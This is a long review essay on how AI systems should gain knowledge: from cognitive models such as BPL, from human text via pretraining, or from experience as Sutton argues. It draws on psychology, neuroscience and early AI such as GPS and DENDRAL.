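When the researchers cut the background set from 30 alphabets to five, BPL's error rate stayed close to 4 percent, while the convolutional network's rose to more than 22 percent. They also asked people and BPL to draw new examples of a character after seeing it once. Judges picked out the machine's drawings 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. After the researchers removed learning to learn from BPL, the judges were right 80 percent of the time.

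These results are impressive for so little data, but BPL had the advantage of learning from recorded pen strokes, while the networks learned only from images. BPL also imitates people in all three ways described in the first section. It copies a theory of human cognition, in which people recognise a letter by working out how to write it. Its designers also built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, and they trained it on human output. The test doesn't show how much each of these contributed, though the versions with parts missing show that the structure mattered.

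Neural networks improved over the next three years, mostly on easier versions of the test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, retrained one of the best new methods on the original task. Its error rate was 13.7 percent, compared with 4.0 percent when the choices came from different alphabets and the training set included extra characters made by rotating the real ones. One network beat BPL, with 1.5 percent, but only when trained with rotated characters and distorted images. Nobody had yet built a single network that attempted all five of the original tasks, which include inventing new characters as well as recognising them.

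### DeepMind's reply

*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was DeepMind's reply. Hassabis was a co-author, so the reply was not a dismissal of brains and minds as a guide. Botvinick and colleagues accepted the list of ingredients and agreed that intelligence depends on rich internal models, but they wanted agents to learn those models for themselves, with as little hand engineering as possible. They called this missing ingredient autonomy.

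Botvinick and colleagues' main argument is that designing detailed models by hand is hard to scale across domains. Lake and colleagues could design a good model of handwriting because they knew that people write in strokes, and designers can also draw on the mature sciences of physics and psychology. Botvinick and colleagues asked who could write an equally detailed model of human dialogue, architecture, ice skating or Japanese cuisine. Even the video game Frostbite involves knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears and what it means to have three lives. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of concept-learning models, describes the same trade-off. A model that concentrates on one class of concepts is easier to work with, but its language for representing them becomes more rigid.

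Botvinick and colleagues also questioned how to count the five or thirty alphabets used to train BPL. Lake and colleagues had complained that neural networks needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answered that BPL depends on its designer's pretraining, because the designer has spent years reading and writing and builds the results into the model.

The question about cookery is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to build a general intelligence by designing a separate model like BPL for each task. The argument about pretraining proves less. It shows that BPL's small training set understates what went into it, but not that a network could have learned as much from the same five alphabets. If the designer's experience counts as training data, so does the evolution that prepared a baby's brain, and by that standard nobody learns from little data. Both sides agreed that the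 prior knowledge has to come from somewhere. Lake and his co-authors responded in *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017) that most commentators liked the ingredients but disagreed about their origin and structure.

DeepMind's researchers were also happy to build general assumptions into a network, as long as its specific knowledge came from learning. For example, a network could start with the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image.

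### How the cognitive side has moved

Language models learned to converse from text, without anyone writing down a model of dialogue, and this has changed what many cognitive scientists think. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, reviewed three abilities that researchers used to cite as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols by rules: combining known parts in new ways, producing endless new sentences, and learning quickly from a few examples. They concluded that modern networks show all three to a degree comparable with people, who are not perfectly systematic either. For instance, about two thirds of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

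They give much of the credit to meta-learning, or learning to learn. Researchers give a network thousands of small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and some new cases to get right. The network gets better at guessing from few examples, without a designer telling it what to assume. This answers much of the 2016 doubt about whether ordinary networks could acquire such assumptions. But Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. So symbols may still be the right way to describe the problems that minds solve, even if neither brains nor networks solve them by following symbolic rules.

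In *Reason to Play* (May 2026), Botos, Kumar and colleagues made a direct comparison. The team included Tenenbaum, a co-author of the 2016 paper, and Summerfield, a co-author of the DeepMind reply. They took the records of an earlier experiment, in which 32 people had learned unfamiliar video games in a brain scanner, and gave the same games to several kinds of program. One program, EMPA, came from the cognitive approach. It starts with a hand-coded vocabulary of what can happen in such games and works out which rules apply. The others included two reinforcement learners and eight language models trained to reason step by step.

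The researchers measured how far each program's learning times were from people's, where 0 is a perfect match. The best language model scored 0.28 and EMPA 0.49, while the reinforcement learners scored above 3 because they needed far more play. The language models' internal states also predicted brain activity about ten times better than the reinforcement learners' did. But EMPA was closer to people at repeating a win. After first winning a level, people won it again in about 32 moves and EMPA in about 34, while the language models took between 45 and 88, sometimes because they copied their first winning route, including its detours.

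Seven of the eight language models matched human learning times better than a program whose designers had described the world of the games for it, which weakens the case for hand-built cognitive models. The two programs that learned from scratch were the least like people, so the result doesn't support that approach either. The language models also had some help, since they received the positions of objects as text and a general description of how such games work.

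Other recent work suggests that the emphasis on explicit models of the world was right, but that designers don't have to write the models themselves. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, scored 7.8 percent when it played directly and 61.1 percent with standard tools for writing code. *Twin* then made it write a program that simulated the game, and did not let it move until the simulation reproduced everything that had happened so far. The model planned inside the simulation and corrected the program whenever a prediction failed. Its score rose to 93.3 percent.

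That is close to what Lake and colleagues meant by learning as model building. Here the researchers supplied the procedure, and the language model discovered the rules. But the procedure may not be necessary. Skoutnev and colleagues report that a rival system called PRO-LONG, which only gives the agent a searchable record of all its moves, scored 94.6 when allowed more actions. Its agents began building world models without being told to, and one reinvented the check against past moves.

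Pretraining on games can also speed up learning without an explicit program. The network in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) learned 62 percent of the mechanics of unfamiliar games within a hundred exposures, because it had been pretrained on other games and was updated after every move. In 2016 Lake and colleagues suspected that practice on many games would not be enough by itself for a network to learn as fast as people do. They may still be right, since a hundred exposures is a lot compared with the few minutes people need to grasp Frostbite.

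Some cognitive scientists now look to people for help with another problem, deciding when to think at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) studied how novices approach 121 new board games, including how they judge a game before playing it. It suggests that a flexible AI system should be able to decide whether a task is worth thinking about.

### Models of the whole mind

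BPL covers one small ability. Cognitive architectures are an older attempt to model the whole mind as a set of parts, such as memories, goals and a way to choose the next step, that stays the same from task to task. They continue the work of Newell and Simon, and the two best known come from Carnegie Mellon University.

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created in the early 1980s, works with if-then rules. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it treats that choice as a new problem and searches for an answer. It then stores the answer as a rule, so it won't have to search next time. This is a simple explanation of why practice makes people faster.

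ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson, makes numerical predictions about how long people take, what they forget and what mistakes they make. In its basic equation, the strength of a memory depends on how often and how recently a person has used it:

strength = t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the uses, and recall time is proportional to 1 divided by the strength. A fact that someone used once, 4 seconds ago, has a strength of 0.5. After 100 seconds the strength falls to 0.1, so recall should take five times as long. Anderson and his colleagues also used the theory to build algebra tutoring software that follows a pupil's steps and detects likely misunderstandings.

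As theories of the mind, these architectures explain details that a language model does not, at least not in a form anyone can read. But they have not scaled as a route to general AI. In most applications, people had to write the rules for each task. A version of Soar flew simulated military aircraft in a large American exercise in 1997, but it needed thousands of hand-written rules. Neither architecture has learned to see or use language from raw data at anywhere near the scale of modern networks. The question about Japanese cuisine applies equally to them and to BPL.

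### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta when he published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The paper proposes an AI system that copies the overall organisation of an animal's mind and learns everything else. LeCun also starts from the speed of natural learning. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, and he thinks this is possible because people and animals first learn how the world works, mostly by watching it.

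The architecture has six parts. A perception module estimates the present state of the world. An actor proposes a series of actions, and a world model predicts their outcomes. A cost module adds up how bad those outcomes are, and the actor revises its proposal to make the total as low as possible. A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to the task at hand. The designer fixes part of the cost, which is like hunger or pain in an animal. The rest comes from a critic, a value function with the sign reversed, which learns to predict future costs.

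Most of LeCun's proposal concerns how to train the world model. A model that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes its effort on details like the movement of leaves, which nobody can predict. His alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present scene into a list of numbers that summarises it, another does the same for a later scene, and a predictor tries to get from the first list to the second:

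error = ‖predicted summary − actual summary‖²

The summaries can leave out the leaves. But if the networks gave every scene the same summary, the error would be zero and the model would be useless, so the training has to prevent this.

Meta tested part of the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. This is good evidence that AI can learn physics by observation, but it falls far short of demonstrating the full architecture.

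LeCun's design has much in common with Sutton's standard agent. The main difference is that LeCun expects an agent to learn mostly by observing, because trial and error takes too many trials, while Sutton expects it to learn mostly from the results of its own actions.

### What AI owes to psychology and neuroscience

Supporters of this strategy also argue from history that general methods themselves came from studying minds. The vision scientist Shimon Ullman has written that early AI researchers turned to brain circuits because nervous systems were the only things then known to carry out complex computations. On this account, today's deep networks are a highly simplified model of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If so, Sutton's best examples partly support his opponents' case.

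Artificial neurons came from biology. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple units that add up their inputs and fire if the total is high enough. Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine from such units in the late 1950s. But backpropagation, the method that trains modern networks, came from calculus. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection accordingly. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons seem unable to send the necessary signals backwards. Lake and colleagues note that neuroscientists have not found such a mechanism or ruled one out. They add that it was a good thing AI researchers did not wait for neuroscientists to do so.

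Convolution is a better case. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to it across a slightly larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers of units modelled on the two kinds of cell, and LeCun trained similar networks with backpropagation in the late 1980s. Engineers changed the idea, though, by using the same filter at every position in an image. A brain has different cells for each position and cannot copy what one has learned to the rest.

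Temporal-difference learning owes more to psychology than to neuroscience. Sutton's first degree was in psychology, and he and Andrew Barto developed the method partly to explain experiments in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food. An earlier theory, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, held that animals learn when an outcome differs from what they expected. Temporal-difference learning compares each prediction with the next one, which also explains why an animal can come to expect food after a light that precedes a bell, even if only the bell was ever followed by food. Still, Samuel's checkers program had used a similar rule in 1959 without drawing on animal research. It adjusted its score for a position towards the score it got by looking further ahead.

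The same method later explained something in the brain. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that received juice after a signal. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. The temporal-difference error when the juice arrives is then:

- 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 before the monkey has learned to expect it
- 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 once the signal has made the monkey expect it
- 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if the monkey expects it and it does not come

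Dopamine cells fired strongly when a reward was unexpected, did not react when it was expected, and fell below their usual rate when an expected reward did not come. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the interpretation that this firing matches the prediction error in an equation Sutton had published years earlier. AI research again led to a finding about the brain in 2020, when a team from DeepMind and Harvard found that some dopamine cells in mice are tuned to higher reward predictions than others. The team had looked for this because a recent reinforcement learning method predicted a range of possible rewards instead of a single average.

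Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concluded from this kind of history that AI researchers were loosely inspired by the brain but ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. He co-wrote the 2016 paper, so he is not opposed to AI research learning from people. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) likewise described a "minor revolution" in neuroscience, as researchers began to use deep networks as theories of how brains perceive and act. One reason for the imbalance may be that measurements of a brain don't show which of its features matter. Researchers usually need a theory of the computation before they can recognise it in the data, as happened with dopamine.

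In 2016, Lake and colleagues drew the related conclusion that too little was known for certain about the brain to use it to rule out theories of intelligence, and that cognitive science was a safer guide. But cognitive science deserves little credit for the most successful AI of recent years. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) traced language technology from its beginnings to today's chatbots and found that it had moved steadily away from the science of human language. He also concluded that building machines that talk has not taught researchers much about how people talk. The similarities that Botos and colleagues found between language models and human players may change that, but nobody designed the models to have them.

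## The case for starting from human text

The position behind today's strongest models is that a system should learn first from human text and then from its own successes and failures. Its supporters mostly agree with Sutton that imitation alone is not enough, but they think a learner needs a starting point and that human text is the best one available.

Developers train these models in three stages. During pretraining, the model's error on each token (a word or piece of a word) is:

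error = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. If p was 1/2, the error is 1 bit, and if p was 1/1,024, it is 10 bits. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of good answers that people wrote or chose. In the last stage, the model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called this stage the major addition of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models trained on mathematics and coding puzzles learned to divide a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when a step failed.

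### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Sutton points to squirrels as proof that an agent can learn about the world without imitating anyone. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replied that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. It could not do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is maturation, and that the rest is more like fine-tuning a network that evolution has already trained.

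AI developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train models on text from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of weights reasonable values before reinforcement learning begins. Trask makes a similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*. He grants that babies and animals don't learn by imitation, but thinks that relearning everything evolution and culture have discovered would take an enormous amount of computation.

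Karpathy calls a language model trained on human text a "ghost", an imperfect replica distilled from human documents, rather than an animal. Further training might make it more like an animal, or it might stay different and still be useful, as planes are useful without being like birds. He thinks language models lack powerful ideas that developers could adapt from animals, and he sees the bitter lesson as an ideal to pursue but not necessarily reach. He holds both views with "double digit percent uncertainty".

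The zebra example weakens the squirrel example as evidence for learning from scratch, but it does not show that text is a good substitute for evolution. A mammal's genome has roughly three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. A language model with a hundred billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes. Evolution must therefore have found compact instructions for growing a brain that learns well, which is closer to what Sutton is looking for than to a network full of facts. Evolution also selected animals by what happened to them, not by how well they imitated. *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) notes that evolution produced agents that pursue rewards and can choose to imitate, whereas AI developers build an imitator first and hope to turn it into an agent.

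Sutton would avoid starting from nothing each time by copying a digital agent that had already learned about the world, whereas every child has to learn about it again. He told Patel that copying would matter much more than learning from people. But it would not help researchers build the first such agent, which is what they are trying to do.

### Imitation as a source of early successes

Patel's main argument is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem 16 times, with a chance p of solving it each time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

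1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is about 56 percent. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, that figure falls below 0.002 percent. When every attempt fails, they all get the same score, so the model can't learn which was better. Pretraining on human text raises the chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Patel pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole working applications, and that nobody knew how to achieve this by reinforcement learning from scratch.

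He also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous, and describes pretraining as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for a single token. The mathematics partly supports him. If a model earned 1 for producing the same token as the human writer and 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be p, the probability it assigns to that token, which pretraining also tries to raise. But in pretraining the model sees the right token after every guess. A learner that found out only whether it was right would need about 50,000 random guesses, on average, to find the right token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Patel estimates that reinforcement learning on final results teaches a model about one bit per attempt, and an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

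Patel borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels are finite, but nobody could have gone directly from water wheels to solar panels. Patel expects that a later system will learn without human data and outperform every system that used it, as AlphaZero did in Go. But AlphaGo, which started from human games, was already better than any person. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and then to build successors that follow Sutton's vision.

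### Goals and ground truth

Sutton regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, and he told Patel that language models lack one. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction has no effect on which tokens arrive. This fairly describes pretraining, but in the last stage of training developers do give models a goal, and Sutton accepted that in mathematics they "can have a goal to find the proof". His objection therefore applies only to pretraining. A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary on the interview, added that the goals need not be the system's own, since a servant can pursue an employer's goals intelligently.

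Sutton's more fundamental objection is about ground truth. Patel had called pretraining a good prior, meaning a reasonable set of initial beliefs. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a belief about something. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can start with a belief about which action is right and then test it. He thinks a language model's training cannot count as prior knowledge because nothing defines the right thing for the model to say in a conversation.

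Checkable rewards answer most of this objection. Once a program checks the solutions, there is a fact about which next step is more likely to lead to a correct one. The pretrained model already has tendencies that amount to beliefs about this, and reinforcement learning strengthens some and corrects others, which is what Sutton says a prior is for. These tendencies can serve as a prior even though the checking comes later. Patel compared the objection to telling someone not to heat milk to pasteurise it because they will eventually serve it cold.

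It is still unclear how widely such rewards can be used. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a proof works out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. A program can check a proof or test code, but it can't quickly establish whether the advice a company took was good. The rewards also stop when training ends, so a model may never get feedback on a wrong answer it gives a user. The objection fails as an argument against using pretraining as a prior, but it does show that developers can currently test that prior only in some areas.

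### Surprise and learning after release

Sutton also said that language models predict what they should say, not what the world will do in response, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that a model will predict a user's reply if someone asks it to. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but said the answer would not be a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model would not adjust if the answer were wrong.

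This does not describe pretraining accurately. The error formula above is a standard measure of surprise, and the weights change in response to it. The training text also includes both sides of conversations and many accounts of what people did and what happened next. But Sutton is right that the weights normally stop changing when developers release a model. The model can still adapt within a conversation, for example by switching approaches when one is failing, but it does not keep what it learned once the text of that conversation is gone.

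A 2026 essay, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, gives a more careful version of the objection. In its thought experiment, a network like a language model learns to predict the moves of DQN, the Atari program from the previous section, as DQN goes from random play to expertise over a million steps. Developers then freeze the network's weights. To keep improving as DQN would, the network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to another network's weights without changing its own. The essay argues that the only practical way to get this result is to run the learning algorithm itself. Similarly, no set of notes could give a 15-year-old the expertise of someone who has spent 20 years in a field.

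Commenters answered that developers could add learning to a pretrained model. One cited work by the company Sakana AI in which a second network turns new information directly into small changes to a language model's weights. The essay's author replied that such a system might or might not work, but that the new learning would come from changing the weights, not from imitation. So the argument against freezing a model is compatible with training it on human text first.

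Javed, Sutton's partner in the company Oak Lab, drew the same distinction when he spoke to Sequoia. He accepts any amount of pretraining, as long as the model can learn afterwards. He cited Cursor's code-completion models as an exception to the usual practice, because the company updates their weights with data from many users at once. But he doubts that anyone could simply apply Oak Lab's methods to an existing language model. Those methods also learn each weight's step size, so he would train a new model from scratch. If he is right, researchers who start from human text may still need to train new models rather than build on today's.

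### Whether researchers get locked in

Sutton's remaining objection is that researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it. The evidence for this claim about researchers is mixed. Karpathy, who defends pretraining, also thinks that leading laboratories may be concentrating too much on exploiting what they have. But those laboratories adopted reinforcement learning as soon as it worked well on their models, which suggests they are not trying to minimise learning from experience. Investors are also funding alternatives. The Tech reported in May 2026 that LeCun had raised more than a billion dollars for a laboratory that is not using language models. Individual companies may be locked in, but the field as a whole appears less so.

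### Whether language models fit the bitter lesson

According to Karpathy, researchers at the leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit automatically from more computation. They assume that language models are, and the case for this is strong. Nobody wrote the rules of grammar into these models, and the models improved steadily as developers added computation.

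The case against it concerns the data. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* points out that Sutton warned researchers against relying on their own knowledge of a subject, which left a loophole for knowledge that other people supply in the training data. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, but only people can supply good text. Using text written by another model doesn't avoid this, because that model learned from people too. The post also describes how developers choose training data by testing which selection most improves results on particular benchmarks, and compares this with the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

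People also shape the later stages of training by curating the examples for fine-tuning and choosing the tasks for reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the "billions of dollars" paid to doctors, people with PhDs and other experts to write questions and sample answers. It also argues that there is little point in training models in advance to use every piece of software if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level general intelligence is not close if they won't.

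According to Patel's summary, Sutton also complains that language models use a great deal of computation inefficiently, because most of it goes into answering users and the models learn nothing from doing so.

Sutton says that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He told Sequoia that they were a positive example while they could grow by absorbing the internet, but become a negative one when the finite supply of text holds them back. At MIT he said that people would "just have to see" whether another approach replaces them. These views are consistent because his lesson is about what happens over decades. If reinforcement learning keeps improving models after the text runs out, pretraining will have been the first stage of a general method. But if each improvement requires more work from experts, language models will look more like the hand-built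 systems he criticised.

The ICLR post suggests that Sutton's prediction might never apply fully to language, because human knowledge is a large part of what a language system has to model. An agent could learn how objects fall by dropping them, but it can't find out what people mean by a word, or what their laws require, without information from people. The post concludes that progress in language will always depend on human contributions.

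### Whether children and animals learn by imitation

Patel told Sutton that children begin by imitating the people around them. Sutton replied, "What about the first six months?" He said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy, and that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation.

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether newborns imitate. In the best-known experiment, which *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes in detail, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore tested infants 12 to 17 days old. An adult kept a neutral face for 90 seconds, then stuck out their tongue, opened their mouth or pushed out their lips four times in 15 seconds. The infant then had 20 seconds to respond. Six judges who didn't know what the adult had done watched videos of the infants and ranked the three gestures by how likely the infant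 was to be imitating each one. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that the infants did imitate.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, ran a much larger test, showing 106 infants 11 different models, two of them non-social, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The infants' behavior did not depend on what they saw. The researchers could reproduce the apparent imitation that others had reported, but it disappeared when they compared those responses with responses to the additional models. For example, an infant who sticks out its tongue at an adult doing the same is not imitating if it does so just as often at other sights.

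Meltzoff and others later reanalysed the data and reported that the infants had copied tongue movements after all. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* adds that most studies with negative results had tested infants more than a week old. A later meta-analysis, *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers with 949 participants. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.68 standard deviations, but results varied widely. None of 13 differences in method explained the variation, but the researchers' affiliations predicted it. Either some teams use an effective method that nobody has identified, or their research choices produce the effect.

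Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concluded from the 2016 study that people learn to imitate rather than being born able to. According to *The Psychologist*, the ability probably emerges at around six months. So on the evidence so far, Sutton is probably right about the first six months.

His argument is much weaker for older children. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. Some of the demonstrator's actions were useless, such as poking a stick into an upper compartment that had no connection to the reward. The chimpanzees left out the useless actions, but the children copied them. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that many later studies found such copying, called over-imitation, from about 14 months of age.

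Over-imitation continues into adulthood. For *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) put a puzzle box in a public area of Edinburgh Zoo, where a team member posed as a visitor and opened it with some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who watched copied all of those steps, although they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody had asked them to copy. Other researchers have found over-imitation in several cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. Dogs may over-imitate, however. In *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, many dogs copied a useless action at first, though they did so less in later trials.

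Henrich's account of seal hunting explains why copying useless steps can be sensible. A learner can't tell which steps prevent poisoning, and leaving one out could be fatal, so it is safer to copy them all. Someone may then make a small improvement, and the next generation copies that as well. Over hundreds of thousands of years, such changes add up to knowledge that no individual could have worked out. This is a serious problem for Sutton's view that copying is a small addition to trial and error. The mechanism may be small, but if Henrich is right, it accounts for most of the difference between human achievements and a squirrel's.

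Even so, a child's imitation differs from pretraining. Like the child learning to say "Paris" in Sutton's example, anyone who copies another person has to find the right movements for their own body, which psychologists call the correspondence problem. A language model doesn't have this problem, because it reads and writes the same tokens, and each token in the text shows it exactly what to produce. Karpathy therefore agrees with Sutton that animals do not learn from direct examples of correct output. He suggests that the closest equivalent to human learning would be to show a model a problem and a person's worked example, then reward it for solving the problem itself. Sutton and Javed could accept this, since Javed told Sequoia that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture.

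## The case that intelligence rests on knowledge, not on a few principles

In the 1970s many AI researchers came to think that machines, like Henrich's seal hunters, depend mainly on accumulated knowledge. They had found some general principles of problem solving, but programs full of expert knowledge did far better on real problems. A few researchers went further and doubted that intelligence rests on a short list of principles.

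### Minsky's and Marr's doubts

Minsky gave this view its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as a huge collection of simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. One of his examples comes from an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which an adult pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one. Five-year-olds usually think the tall jar holds more, while older children know the amount is the same. Minsky's explanation is that a young child has one process that compares heights and another that compares widths, and usually relies on height. An older child also has a process that manages these two. When the two comparisons conflict, it overrides both and uses another process that tracks whether anyone added or removed water. No part of this system understands quantity. Minsky concluded that the power of intelligence "stems from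 our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

Minsky's laboratory had been moving in this direction for years. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the American defence research agency, called using many kinds of knowledge in one system the field's central problem. But his theory is as hard to test as the hypothesis that reward is enough, because one can always suppose that the mind has a process for any given ability.

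David Marr, a vision scientist at MIT, made the question more precise by distinguishing two kinds of problem (Marr, 1977, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Some problems have a clean theory of what a system has to compute and why, whatever procedure it uses. An example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A digital computer and a set of lenses carry it out in different ways, but the mathematics is the same and only has to be discovered once. In other problems, many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". Marr's example was protein folding. Only a few of the forces on the molecule matter at any moment, but nearly all of them matter at some point, so a theory that leaves some out will fail. He suspected that English grammar was a problem of this kind too.

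Marr still wanted researchers to look for principles. He warned that failing to find a clean theory does not prove there isn't one, and that a large, clumsy program can hide a simple theory that its programmers missed. He thought they should start with problems that probably have clean theories, especially things people do fluently, like seeing. He thought little of Newell and Simon's models of human problem solving, because he believed the two had studied a mechanism instead of a problem.

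Machine learning has since made progress on Marr's protein example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Nobody has found a simple theory of folding, so Marr may have been right about the problem. But nobody had to write down all the interactions, because a neural network learned to predict the shapes from known structures, with some help from its designers' knowledge of proteins. Learning can therefore solve some problems for which we have no simple theory. Sutton would agree, since he also thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. Minsky's and Marr's arguments are stronger against a simple theory of what minds contain than against a simple theory of how they learn.

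### The General Problem Solver

The first serious attempt at a general method was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon began in 1957. It worked by reducing the differences between a present state and a goal:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look in a table for an action that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible, take it and compare again.
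4. If something prevents the action, make removing that obstacle a new goal and start again from step 1.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and wants is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery, so the parent's next goal is to get one. A garage has batteries, so the goal after that is to telephone the garage.

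By 1969 GPS had solved eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and some simple integrals. It used the same procedure each time, so in that sense it was general. But for every new kind of problem, people had to describe the possible states and actions, fill in the table, and rank the differences by importance. A good ranking could make a puzzle easy, so some of the intelligence was in the preparation. The puzzles were also small. On larger problems there were too many possible actions to try, and the program had no specialised knowledge to rule most of them out.

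According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his later career working on the limitations that kept such models from becoming a general theory of the mind, and this work led to Soar. The approach remained influential in psychology for longer than in AI. Ohlsson writes in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) that the approach dominated the study of problem solving for more than three decades but stopped driving research on complex thought in the early 1990s.

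### DENDRAL

DENDRAL, which a Stanford group started in 1965, did more than any other program to change AI researchers' minds. It was meant to work out a molecule's structure using data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and records the masses of the pieces. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, wanted such a program to help look for signs of life on Mars. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) recall that Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum first built a simple version and showed it to the chemist Carl Djerassi, who saw how stupid it was. They then asked him what knowledge he had that the program lacked.

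DENDRAL started with a general method that listed every possible structure for a given set of atoms, predicted the spectrum of each, and compared it with the real one. This was too slow for all but small molecules, so its developers added rules from chemists. One rule detects ketones, a family of molecules with a carbon and an oxygen atom in the middle that together weigh 28 units. A ketone tends to break on one side of this pair or the other, and either break can leave a piece that includes the pair. The masses of these two pieces add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because the pair is counted twice. Butanone, a common solvent, weighs 72 and produces pieces of 43 and 57, and 43 + 57 = 72 + 28. With rules like this, DENDRAL could reduce the eleven possible structures for butanone's atoms to one before it began its detailed search.

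The most famous result concerns a larger molecule, with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, showed how each kind of knowledge reduced the number of structures to consider:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
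| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for magnetic resonance data | 1 |

This is weaker evidence for the importance of knowledge than it looks, because the last step, which removed more than a million candidates, required a second instrument as well as rules for reading it. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, admitted that human experts could not find the answer from the mass spectrum alone either.

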